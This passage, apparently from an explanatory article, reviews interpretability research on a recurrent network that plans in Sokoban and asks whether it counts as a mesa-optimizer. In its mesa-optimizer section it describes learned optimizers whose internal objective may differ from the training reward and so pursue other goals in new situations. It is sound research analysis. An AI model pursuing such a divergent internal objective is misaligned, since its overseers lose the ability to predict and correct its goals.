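| Transition model | Kernels that carry a push to the next square, and signals that stop routes at obstacles | How a push affects other boxes and where the agent can walk |
| Heuristic function | Stronger growth straight ahead than around corners | Why routes grow towards boxes and targets |
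| Value function | Competition between directions at a square | A score for a plan that covers the whole level |

The network differs most from ordinary search in that it doesn't represent future boards. An empty 8×8 board has about 38 million arrangements of four identical boxes and an agent, and a search program has to tell apart the ones it visits. The network instead considers each box separately, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out. This takes far less computation, because a single box has only 64 possible squares. But many of the difficulties in Sokoban come from boxes blocking each other, and a set of separate routes doesn't directly represent those conflicts, so the network needs some further mechanism to detect them.

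The transition model has a similar gap. The kernels between box channels have no input for the agent's position, so they can't exclude pushes the agent can't make. Taufeeque and colleagues also count the erasure of executed moves as evidence for a transition model. But the network erases a move only after the next observation shows the agent's new position, so the erasure keeps the stored route up to date without predicting anything.

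The heuristic function also works differently from the one in A*. A* adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left and uses the total to choose the next position to expand. In the network, every active square passes on activation at every tick, so the heuristic affects how strongly each route grows, not which position is expanded next.

### What changed between versions

The final version of the paper, for ICLR 2026, makes more cautious claims than the June 2025 version. Taufeeque and colleagues dropped the value function from the title and abstract.

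| Subject | June 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Interpreting learned search*, with a transition model and a value function in the subtitle | *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, with only planning in the subtitle |
| Path activations | Hold the plan and are analogous to a value function | Hold future moves |
| Extension kernels | Form a transition model | Represent part of a learned transition model |
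| Algorithm | Has mechanisms analogous to parts of classic bidirectional search | Is a bidirectional, planning-like algorithm |

The newer wording fits the evidence better. "Part of a learned transition model" is compatible with the missing effects on other boxes and on the agent's access. Describing the activations as future moves avoids the problems with step penalties and with activation that spreads forward along a route.

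In June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues had analysed only one network. They were "fairly confident" that their results would hold for other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban, because networks trained by different groups performed similarly. The later version adds the four extra training runs, which directly test whether the results for the channels and the straight extension kernels hold in other networks.

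### The mesa-optimizer claim

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training optimizes a network's weights to increase reward. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself optimizes, by searching through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the training reward, so a system that did well in training could pursue something else in new situations. Taufeeque and colleagues define the term more loosely, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning.

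The looser definition covers very simple systems. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network from an earlier FAR.AI project in February 2023. The network marked dead ends as negative and spread the negative values back to the nearest junction. If every branch at a junction except the way out was negative, the junction became negative too. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but says its range of goals is too narrow for it to be of much use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

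FAR.AI called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer before anyone had traced its weights. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, from 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that they had replicated "the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found". Their technical paper from the same year was more careful and left open the possibility of multi-step heuristics. In June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, pointing to its planning process and learned value function. They claimed that this settled whether such mesa-optimizers exist.

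The claim is reasonable under the looser definition, because the network builds routes that lead boxes to targets, drops some that fail, and acts on the result. The stricter definition also requires an internal objective, and the path activations are a doubtful candidate. Their values rank routes against each other, but the same values also represent the routes, so there is no separate standard for judging them. The channels that mark targets come closer to a represented goal. Researchers could test whether planning depends on these channels by writing a false target into them and checking whether the network builds a route to it. The encoder also detects real targets directly, so the edit would have to compete with its signals.

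Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the learned value differs from the training reward because it omits the penalty of 0.1 per step, but they call the difference benign. It probably is in ordinary levels, where short routes usually connect first anyway. However, the penalty favors the shorter route, while the network favors whichever route connects first. When the researchers gave the longer route a head start, the network chose it.

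One behaviour that Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain also bears on the claim. The agent leaves a box partway to its target and returns to it later, which shortens its walk. The known mechanisms build a route for each box but don't determine when to switch between boxes. An objective for the level as a whole would have to influence choices of this kind. The switching also suggests that some part of the network responds to walking distance, although the path activations apparently don't represent the penalty for a step.

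The other is the network's sensitivity to small changes in an obstacle's shape or the agent's position, even when they don't change which plan is best. An optimizer that compared plans by a score would switch plans after such a change only if the scores were nearly equal. A race between growing routes could be much more sensitive. In the experiment with two routes, one extra missing square reversed the result, even though one route was almost twice as long as the other. Moving the agent might have a similar effect, because the encoder starts route segments at the agent's position as well as at boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.
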